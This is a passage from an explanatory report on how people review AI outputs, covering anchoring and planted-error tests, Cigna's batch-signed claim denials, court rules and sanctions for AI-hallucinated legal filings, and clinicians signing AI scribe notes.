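| Each relaxes because of the other, and both catch only 35% | 0.65 × 0.65 | 42% |

In the last row, two reviewers do slightly worse than one careful reviewer. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's approval has a reason to be less careful and fewer errors to find. If 2% of drafts contain an error and the first reviewer removes 60% of those errors, only 0.8% of drafts still contain one when the second reviewer reads them, which makes the rarity problem worse. It is therefore better for the second reviewer to work without knowing what the first decided.

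An AI checker could serve as the second reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, and a person using several systems together would have to sort through the false alarms from all of them.

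AI checkers also have trouble noticing omissions in clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using a language model to compare notes with transcripts. Given a sound note and a copy with a false statement, the model ranked the sound note higher 79% to 94% of the time. When the copy had an omission instead, the model ranked the sound note higher only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more elaborate method, which listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note, flagged 20.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the complete ones.

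The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as false statements, between a quarter and a third of each. A doctor and an AI checker may therefore miss different errors more often than two doctors do, and the checker will mainly help by finding false statements. Neither is good at finding omissions, so a clinic should not assume that adding a checker will catch them.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

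One remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who first recorded a provisional reading agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so the protocol did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

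Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether 70 American clinicians did better when they saw a diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 before or after recording their own. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%. Those who recorded their own first scored 75%, rising to 82% after they saw the AI's and could revise their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

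The trial had no planted errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually right. The result shows the possible downside of judging first when the AI is reliable, but not how much judging first helps when the AI is wrong. Even with this reliable AI, among the clinicians who judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of all cases after they saw the AI's answers.

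Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the clinician's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of cases where clinicians answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The simple solution is to have the software analyse the case before it receives the clinician's view, and show the result afterwards.

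*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes that accountants record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, but does not test whether this improves their decisions. It warns that people can become anchored to their own first mistake, and that compulsory checks can become a formality. Recording a judgment first makes most sense when it takes little time, as with a diagnosis or a dose. A doctor who had to write a whole note before seeing an AI scribe's draft would no longer need the draft.

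### Warnings and planted errors

A warning can direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs that need it most. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of assessments by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

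This is the best evidence so far that a simple change to the screen can help. But Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together, so it's unclear which one worked. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, so the three rating models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, similar models may make it too, so the light could stay green and the physician could check the answer less carefully.

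An organisation can also plant errors in its reviewers' normal work. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener about the test. These tests measure how many of the weapons each screener catches, and they make threats seem less rare. In a laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, people missed fewer targets when they became rare again.

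If a clinic plants 50 errors in AI drafts and a doctor catches 30, the doctor's estimated catch rate is 60%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. If the doctor also finds 30 real errors, the clinic can estimate that the drafts contained about 50 real errors and that the doctor missed about 20. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. A clinic that plants misspelled drug names, for example, will learn little about how often its doctors catch omissions.

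A planted wrong dose could reach a patient's chart. The clinic's software should block any draft that still contains one, even if the doctor has signed it. If the software can't guarantee that, the clinic should run the tests on copies of old notes, even though doctors will then know they are being tested and may read more carefully than usual.

### Workload limits in cervical cytology

American law has limited reviewers' workloads for decades in cervical cytology, where screeners search slides of mostly normal cells for a few that could signal cancer. Most slides contain none, so the screeners face the rarity problem all day. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some laboratories paid overworked screeners by the slide and that they missed cancers. Congress tightened the law the following year, and the resulting federal regulations, in section 493.1274 of title 42, combine several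 controls:

- a screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no fewer than eight hours, with a proportionally lower limit for a shorter day;
- a supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener according to performance, and reviews it at least every six months;
- the laboratory records how many slides each person examined and how many hours it took;
- a more senior person rescreens at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative, including some from high-risk patients, before the laboratory reports those results;
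- when a patient has a serious abnormality, the laboratory re-examines that patient's negative slides from the previous five years.

Screeners also take an annual test on slides with known answers. Screeners working at the daily maximum have just under five minutes per slide, and the regulations state that this maximum is not a performance target.

Rescreening removes few errors directly. If a laboratory reports 5,000 negative cases and 50 are wrong, a random 10% sample will contain about five of the errors, so even a perfect second reader will leave about 45 uncorrected. Rescreening is mainly useful for showing which screeners miss too much, so that a supervisor can lower their limits. The five-year review adds information that a sample can't, because a later cancer reveals errors nobody suspected at the time.

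Automation can also weaken the workload limit in these rules. Some systems select the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and a slide counts as only half toward the limit if the screener examines just those parts, so a screener could in principle examine 200 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that screeners in laboratories using such systems average no more than 70 a day.

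A hospital could use the same structure for AI-drafted notes. It would track how many drafts each doctor reviews and how long they spend, set each doctor's limit from their measured catch rate, and have a second person check some approved notes against the visit recordings. It should not copy the number, because a slide and a note take different amounts of work. The limit would also have to account for the doctor's other work that day, since someone who reviews 20 notes after seeing 30 patients is probably more tired than someone who has only reviewed notes.

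### Reading time and Cigna's PxDx

Software can record how long a draft was open before someone approved it. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read. A doctor who opens it for the first time and signs it after ten seconds cannot have read it all. If the note was open for five minutes, the doctor may have read it or may have been on the phone. The time a draft was open can therefore help detect approvals given without review, but it should not count as proof of a good review.

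Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described an extreme example at the health insurer Cigna in a March 2023 investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PxDx system compared each test or procedure on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed without opening patients' files, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

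Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month, which would take 20 hours at that average.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine procedures, that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, and that the system was simple sorting software, not AI. The timing of the reviews matters less to a patient who receives an unexpected bill. The point about sorting software is fair, but PxDx is relevant here because of how people approved its output, and none of Cigna's replies shows that the doctors read the files.

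A doctor can't open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, let alone judge whether a test was necessary, so reviewers caught effectively none of the errors that only the record would reveal. The denials still carried a doctor's approval. Cigna's files contained evidence that nobody was reading the medical records, yet the company defended the process even after reporters published the figures.

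## What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure spells out what a lawyer's signature on a filing in US federal court asserts. A lawyer who signed filings the way Cigna's doctors signed denials would break it. Some courts think the rule, which is much older than generative AI, is still enough, while others have added to what every signer asserts. An English advisory body wants extra declarations only for evidence.

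### Rule 11 and reasonable inquiry

At least one lawyer must sign every pleading and written motion in a federal civil case. A party without a lawyer signs in person. Filing through a lawyer's electronic account, with the lawyer's name in the signature block, counts as signing. In *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), the chambers of Magistrate Judge Jason A. Robertson in Oklahoma remind lawyers and self-represented parties alike that anyone who presents a filing certifies that it is the product of reasonable inquiry. To the best of their knowledge after that inquiry, they certify that:

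- the filing has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a non-frivolous argument for changing the law;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are marked as claims that further investigation will probably support;
- its denials of the other side's factual claims are warranted by the evidence.

An invented case fails the test for legal arguments, and invented testimony fails the test for factual claims, whether a person or a program invented them.

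The inquiry must be reasonable under the circumstances, and honest belief is not enough. A lawyer who honestly believes a chatbot's citations but never looks them up has probably broken the rule, although a lawyer who reads a difficult decision and misunderstands it has not necessarily done so. When the federal rules committee strengthened Rule 11 in 1983, its notes listed circumstances that matter, including how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another member of the bar. Depending on ChatGPT does not meet that description, because it is not a member of the bar. A lawyer will rarely be able to claim a lack of time either, since anyone with a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two.

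The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a signer cannot leave the judgment to a trusted subordinate or partner, because the signature represents that the signer "personally has applied his own judgment". The decision also confined sanctions to the individual who signed, but since a 1993 amendment, a law firm ordinarily shares responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers.

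An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the lawyer and allow 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A judge can also act without a motion by ordering the lawyer to show cause, which means explaining why the court should not impose a sanction. The penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter similar conduct by the lawyer and others in the same position.

Many state courts have similar rules. In a case described in LexBlog's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery called the signature a certification to the tribunal. Counsel conceded that nobody had verified the AI's output before filing the brief. The court did not object to the use of AI, but it held that hallucinated legal propositions raise an inference that the signer broke the rule, which the signer must then rebut.

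### ABA Formal Opinion 512 and the duty to supervise

The rules of professional conduct apply to what a lawyer submits to a court, as Rule 11 does, but also to the work behind it, including work that never leaves the office. The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model versions of these rules, which the states adopt with changes. In July 2024, its ethics committee applied the model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, but disciplinary authorities and courts often consult such opinions when interpreting their own rules.

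Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has compared an AI tool's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to reread every contract. The requirements for court filings are stricter. Before submitting a filing, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and failures to include controlling authority.

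The duty of candour continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a filing contained a false statement of law or material fact has to correct it, even if the mistake was honest. The lawyers in *Mata* did themselves more harm by defending the invented cases than by citing them.

Model Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Model Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of help from nonlawyers, including outside services. Under Opinion 512, a firm's managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff follow them, for example through training. A partner can therefore breach a duty without signing anything. In *Farris*, Howe had to supervise both an employee and a program.

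These duties are hard to enforce before something goes wrong. A court sees the filing but not the firm's policy, and nobody inspects most firms to find out whether they have one.

### Relying on the existing signature

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed asking for a certificate as well as a signature. Lawyers and self-represented litigants would state either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. According to Elrod, thirteen judges, professors and practitioners commented, and many argued that the existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the certificate in 2024 and posted a reminder on its website.

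The brief in *Fletcher v. Experian* tested that decision. Robert Fletcher had sued a lender and a credit reporting agency after someone opened a car finance account in his name. The trial judge found that his lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had not done even a minimal investigation, and ordered him and his firm to pay about $33,000. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, was the only one to sign the reply brief in the appeal against that order. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements in it. One of the fabricated quotations was attributed to the opponent's brief. Another passage described an earlier decision as reversing a sanction that it had upheld.

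Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not mention AI. When the judges asked which versions, she named several legal databases, but the judges could not find the false quotations in the case summaries there. When they asked directly about AI, she admitted using it, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court did not believe her and concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief and that she had verified none of it. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

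The brief was also an unnecessary gamble, since real authorities supported at least part of the appeal. The court had already thrown out the sanctions against Jaffer in January 2026 because he had not had enough opportunity to defend his investigation.

The certificate would have required Hersh to answer a direct question before she filed, which might have prompted a lawyer who had forgotten to check to go back and do so. But Hersh left AI out of her first answer to a court order, so it is doubtful that she would have answered truthfully on a form. The certificate would mostly have given the court a second false statement to punish. Elrod wrote that the existing rules are "well equipped to handle" such cases, and the fine supports that claim as far as punishment goes. The court had also concluded in 2024 that those rules were sufficient to *deter* misconduct with AI, but Elrod's opinion described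 the problem as getting worse.

Other American courts do require disclosure. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an English consultation paper, quotes a 2024 local rule of the federal court in northern Texas that requires disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. Appeals from that court go to the Fifth Circuit, so a lawyer from Dallas could need a disclosure for the trial court but none for the appeal. The paper also quotes an order by a magistrate judge in Philadelphia, José Arteaga, who wants lawyers to name the tool, explain how they used it, mark the passages it generated and certify that they have verified every citation.

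### Florida widens what every signer asserts

Florida's requirements also varied within the state, because several judicial circuits had issued their own orders on disclosing AI. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced those orders with a single rule for every filing, in force since June 15, 2026. Anyone who signs a document now represents that the legal authorities identified in it "exist and are accurately cited". Signers already had to represent that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay.

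The new wording does not mention AI, so nobody has to decide whether a grammar checker or a search engine counts as AI. A lawyer who copies a bad citation from an old brief makes the same false representation as one who takes it from a chatbot. The rule also binds people who represent themselves. After giving the signer notice and a hearing, a court may punish a violation with a reprimand, contempt, costs or attorneys' fees, and may strike the document or dismiss the case.

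An accompanying order bars Florida's courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements through local orders, policies or a judge's individual practices. Courts may still teach litigants about AI and warn them about sanctions.

The new representation about authorities is stricter than it looks, because the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief" qualify the clause on good grounds but not this one. Under a literal reading, a signer who checked carefully and still cited a nonexistent case has made a false representation, although the judge need not punish it. Under Rule 11, the court would first consider whether the inquiry had been reasonable. LoDuca, who read the *Mata* filing for flow and grammar, could have truthfully represented that he had read the document, but not that its authorities existed.

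"Accurately cited" is less clear. It surely covers a wrong volume number, and probably an invented quotation. It might not cover a correct citation to a real case for something the judges never decided. If it doesn't, a court would have to treat the misstatement as a lack of good grounds, and the signer could again claim honest belief. False holdings are now among the more common and difficult errors, so the Florida court should settle this. The new clause also doesn't cover invented testimony or omitted precedents. The court adopted the amendment without publishing it for comment first, and accepted comments until August 11.

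### England would vary the duty by document

The Civil Justice Council advises on the civil courts of England and Wales. Its working group on AI, chaired by the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, published the consultation paper in February 2026 and a final report on October 29. The group distinguishes documents in which lawyers argue a case from documents that supply evidence.

The group would not make lawyers declare that they used AI to prepare arguments or statements of case, the documents that set out each side's claim or defence. The consultation paper proposed that naming the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for the document should be enough. English lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court, and judges who find a breach can respond with anything from a public admonition to a referral to the police. The paper also warned that it will be hard to tell when a lawyer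 has used AI as it becomes part of ordinary legal software, and that a declaration could raise more questions for the court and add to delays. Naming the tool might also suggest that responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the software. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* confirms that the final report rejects a general duty to name tools. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, notes that the report also rejects making parties ask permission to use AI.

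Witness statements get different treatment because their value depends on whose words they are. A lawyer can adopt an argument that software wrote, after checking the authorities, but nobody can adopt a memory in this way. English rules already call for a witness's evidence to be in the witness's own words as far as practicable, and in July the council reported concerns from the consultation that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". The final report recommends that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the group is concerned with the result rather than which tool the witness or lawyer used. A statement that a lawyer prepares and signs is exempt unless the lawyer is giving evidence as a witness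 of fact.

The consultation paper would have had the lawyer make this declaration for trial statements. Having the witness make it instead relies on the person who knows what they remember, but the witness may not know what happened to the text after the interview. If a solicitor records an interview and software turns the transcript into smooth paragraphs, the witness could honestly sign a false declaration. The paper acknowledged that AI-prepared statements could mislead unless someone had to keep the notes or audio of the interview. With that record, an opponent could compare the statement with what the witness first said.

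Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* worry that the word "influenced" could cover routine preparation and research. Suppose a witness in a building dispute asks a chatbot to put two years of emails in date order, then writes the statement unaided. The chronology may have changed what the witness remembers, or at least chose to mention. Guidance with examples would help more than another definition.

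The proposal would let experts use AI, since their evidence consists of opinion and analysis, not personal memory. If AI has generated or influenced the substance of a report, the expert would have to declare it in enough detail for the opponent and the court to test the evidence. The consultation paper cited a survey of 525 expert witnesses in which 20% had used AI in that role. It also cited *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally gave the court misinformation. Undisclosed AI use could also put the other side's expert at a disadvantage.

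None of this is law yet. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft a practice direction and amend the rules on experts. Some judges have already acted. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that an English judge had told experts to be open about their use of AI. The group's remit did not include people without lawyers, who have no professional regulator, but the group called on the council to address their use of AI urgently.

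| Problem | Fifth Circuit: existing signature | Florida: wider signature | England: duty varies by document (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer cites an invented case | Breaks the general duty of accuracy | Contradicts a specific representation | Breaks the lawyer's professional duties |
| A self-represented litigant cites one | The court can impose sanctions | Contradicts the same representation | Left for later guidance |
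| AI rewrites a witness's account | No special declaration | No special declaration | The witness could not truthfully sign the declaration |
| AI writes part of an expert's analysis | No special declaration | No special declaration | The expert must disclose and explain it |
| A lawyer uses AI carefully and checks everything | Nothing to disclose | Nothing to disclose | Nothing to disclose for legal argument |

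Florida's approach is better for briefs because it turns a vague duty into a statement that a judge can test in minutes. The English proposal is better for evidence, where the existence of authorities is irrelevant. A court could adopt both, and New South Wales already combines similar elements. According to the consultation paper, the state's Supreme Court requires witness statements to include a declaration that AI did not generate their content. It also requires lawyers who use AI for written submissions to verify in the text that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant.

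### When several lawyers are responsible

When a filing carries several lawyers' names, each may assume that another has checked it. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) considered a motion to dismiss that two lawyers had signed and one had filed with his own electronic credentials. The court found eight faulty uses of authority and attributed all eight to both lawyers.

The Sixth Circuit drew finer distinctions between the consequences in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, in an opinion by Judge John K. Bush (2026). Glenn Whiting had brought several lawsuits over an incident at a city fireworks show in 2022. Van Irion represented him in two of the appeals, and Russ Egli represented both Whiting and Irion in the third. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, not counting possible typos.

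The court ordered both lawyers to supply copies of every authority, and to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. They answered none of the questions. They argued that the order was void because a judge had not signed it, that the court was harassing them, and that the questions intruded on legal privilege. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the court rejected the privilege claim, which means that judges in the circuit can ask how a lawyer checked a brief even without a rule requiring disclosure in advance.

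The court never found that the lawyers had used AI, and didn't need to. Bush wrote that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

According to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, the two lawyers are jointly and severally liable for the opponents' legal fees and for double costs in all three appeals. The opponents can therefore collect the whole sum from either lawyer, who must then try to recover a share from the other. Each lawyer must also pay the court a $15,000 fine. Liability for fees and costs is joint so that the opponents are compensated even if one lawyer can't pay, while the fines are separate because they are meant to punish each lawyer individually.

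The fees and the fines also rest on different powers. Rule 11 governs the trial courts. On appeal, Rule 38 of the appellate rules lets judges award costs and fees for a frivolous appeal, even an unintentionally frivolous one. The Sixth Circuit added the fines under its inherent power to protect its own proceedings, which required a finding of bad faith. The refusal to explain the citations helped establish that bad faith.

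Local counsel are in a harder position. A lawyer from another state usually needs to work with a local lawyer on a case, and the local lawyer may do little of the writing. Delaware is stricter than most places. Its federal court's local rule, quoted on the blog IPDE, requires Delaware counsel to file all papers, so a Delaware lawyer is often the last person to handle a brief that others wrote.

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct over a brief citing authorities that AI had invented, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said that he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

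This fits the factors from 1983, which include the time available and reliance on another lawyer. It also rewards the candour that Hersh lacked. But the judge still found a violation, so the draft's late arrival reduced the penalty without excusing the breach. Excusing the breach would be dangerous as a general rule, because a firm could then protect its local counsel by always sending drafts at the last minute. Local counsel without time to check can ask for an extension, or insist in advance on receiving drafts a day or two before the deadline.

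An Oregon judge was less lenient in March. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes an order in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that required the local counsel to pay $14,205.66, or 15% of the opponents' costs and fees. He must also attach the opinion to any future request in that district to act as local counsel for an outside lawyer. In a patent case with six lawyers of record, the District of Kansas (2026) released one from further sanctions and punished the rest in proportion to their roles.

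Punishing lawyers in proportion to their roles is fairer than punishing them equally, but it requires evidence of who did what. Lawyers who share a brief should therefore agree in writing who will read which authorities. The person who signs can then see, before filing, whether every authority has been assigned to someone.

### Do sanctions deter?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It listed 2,184 cases worldwide on October 10, 2026. The filers include lawyers, many people representing themselves, and occasionally experts and judges. In February, Elrod counted 239 American cases in the same database, but she included only those involving lawyers, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure growth. The mix of filers matters for policy because the threat of losing a licence can't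 deter filers who don't have one.

The number of cases in the database depends on how many people use AI for filings, how often the filings contain hallucinations, how often somebody notices, and how often a judge then writes about it. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% contain an invented authority, and one in ten of those leads to a recorded decision. The database gains 200 cases. If the number of documents rises to 400,000 the next year and the error rate falls to 1%, the database gains 400 cases, twice as many as the year before, although each document is half as likely to contain an invented authority. If judges and opponents also become twice as likely to notice the errors, it gains 800.

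A falling count could be just as misleading. AI may invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, an error fewer people will notice. Detection also depends on who checks the citations. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd*, the opponents identified fictitious citations within five days of the brief. In *Fletcher*, the judges listed the fictitious citations about three months after Hersh filed. Decisions come later still, so this month's additions to the database partly reflect how people used AI last year.

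For the same reasons, a rising count doesn't prove that sanctions have failed, since it might have risen faster without them. Individual cases do show that a warning is not always enough. In June 2025 another federal court found that Hersh had acted recklessly. It imposed no fine, trusting that she had learned the importance of diligence, and as her firm's managing attorney she swore that the firm had taken measures to reinforce professional standards. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. The court that penalised Irion and Egli also took account of earlier discipline for a lack of candour. But these are by definition lawyers whom sanctions did not deter, and no database records the lawyers who read about *Mata* and began checking every citation.

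The Sixth Circuit hoped that its penalties in *Whiting* would send "the loudest message" possible, but research on crime gives some reason to doubt that harsher penalties work better. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. The finding may not fully apply here, because lawyers have more to lose than most offenders and careless filers may not be weighing risks at all. Still, courts could make detection nearly certain for one type of error by using software to look up every citation on the day of filing. Lawyers who expected a query from the clerk the next morning would have a good reason to look up their citations before filing.

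Researchers could test whether Florida's rule works by drawing random filings from before and after June 15, 2026, checking whether every cited case exists, and comparing the change with that in a state that kept its old rule. They would need to separate the Florida circuits that already had AI orders from those that didn't, and lawyers from self-represented litigants. Checking the quotations would take little more effort, but someone would have to read the cases to find out whether the rule also reduced misstated holdings.

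## What a clinician's signature certifies

Rule 11 lists what a lawyer certifies by signing a filing, but clinicians have no comparable list. Under the US federal regulation 42 CFR 482.24, the person responsible for a hospital service must authenticate the entry for that service in the patient's record, and the entry must be complete, dated and timed. The regulation does not specify what that person must check the entry against before signing. The value of the signature therefore depends largely on what the signer can see at the time.

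| Output | Who signs | What the signature asserts | What the signer can see | What happens to an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation note | The clinician who saw the patient | The note accurately records the visit and the plan | The draft, the chart and, with some products, a transcript or recording | Colleagues rely on it and copy it into later notes |
| Reply to a patient's message | The doctor or nurse who sends it | The clinician stands behind the advice | The message, the draft and the chart, but not the patient | The patient may act on it the same day |
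| Radiology report | The radiologist | The report gives the radiologist's own reading of the images | The images, earlier scans and the reason for the referral | The referring doctor may treat the patient on the basis of it |

### From conversation to signed note

An ambient scribe converts the conversation into text. A language model then organizes that text into a clinical note, often a SOAP note, which covers the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). The clinician edits the draft and signs it.

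Both steps can introduce errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun. A cardiologist will probably notice those errors. The scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about having cancer, which is easier to miss because it looks like an ordinary line in a plan. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues studied, the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, but two products recorded it as given.

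Doctors can recognise these errors if they remember their own decisions. Memory helps them less with what the patient said, particularly through an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two products on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreter errors, such as leaving out a patient's remark about poor hearing. The products carried 55% and 60% of the errors into the note. For the ten errors in translating the patient's words, the figures were 80% and 100%.

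If an interpreter mistranslates what a patient says, a doctor who does not speak the patient's language hears only the mistranslation, so a note that repeats it will match what the doctor remembers. A recording would expose the error only if someone who speaks the patient's language listened to it.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Published error rates for AI scribes vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Taylor and colleagues had 31 physicians at Davis rate drafts from their own visits, while Fox and colleagues checked notes from three products against the transcripts. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a randomized trial in which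 Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with ordinary note-taking.

| Study | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Anything the physician judged invented, misattributed, biased or missing | 18% of 356 drafts had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination and 9.3% a real detail that the scribe misused |
| Fox and colleagues | A fault that survived AI reviewers with instructions to reject any finding they defensibly could | 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one |
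| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | A data point that differed from a human scribe's version | 2% of 2,160 data points |
| Lukac's trial, in Xi | An inaccuracy that physicians reported in a survey | Both products made clinically significant errors |

The 2% and 31.3% figures are closer than they look. If a scribe has a 2% chance of getting each fact wrong, independently of the others, about 33% of its 20-fact notes will contain at least one error. A clinic comparing two products needs to know whether each maker's error rate is per fact, per sentence or per note.

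The reviewer's standard matters even more. Fox and colleagues started with 13,678 suspected errors and kept the 5,898 that seemed important enough to review. Their AI reviewers confirmed 618 of these. In a sample, giving the same model the same evidence but a lenient instruction instead of the strict one raised the share of suspected errors it accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

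Two clinicians then checked samples without knowing the AI reviewers' verdicts, and upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. They also judged the errors they saw that the AI reviewers had rejected to be genuine, which suggests that 31.3% is a low estimate for these notes. But the scribes had no patient record to draw on, whereas in a clinic they often would. A record would have supplied the identities and dates that the scribes invented, and excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8%.

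Taylor and colleagues defined an omission as something the physician would have included when writing the note without AI. The physicians usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit, so they could not have counted a missing symptom that they had also forgotten. Omissions were still the most common error. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six products it compared, although it rated every product's notes good or excellent.

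Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. They also cite a study of eleven products and eighteen human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored the AI notes lower in every respect. Even so, some of the errors in an AI scribe's draft would probably have occurred if the doctor had written the note.

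### What clinicians change before signing

The Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median in ear, nose and throat medicine was 34.4%, though this was based on only 21 notes.

These percentages are a poor measure of how many errors the physicians corrected. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians edit the assessment and plan most heavily. They correct errors and restore missing details, but they also rewrite passages to suit their specialty and to withstand billing and legal scrutiny. A doctor can therefore rewrite a third of a note and leave a wrong dose in it. Correcting that dose would change one word, or 0.25% of a 400-word note.

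Hospitals often rely on clinicians' edits when they call a scribe safe. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it. The evidence came from clinicians auditing their own notes, so it can't show how many errors they signed without noticing. The safety conclusion depends on the review catching errors, and that is what most needs testing.

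### A reply without an AI notice

Suppose a patient with weakened kidneys writes to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The AI drafts a reply telling her to take it with food. That is reasonable advice for many people, but ibuprofen can damage weak kidneys further. Her kidney result is in her chart, but nothing in her message or the draft gives the doctor a reason to look. She can buy the drug without a prescription, so no pharmacist has to check the advice before she follows it.

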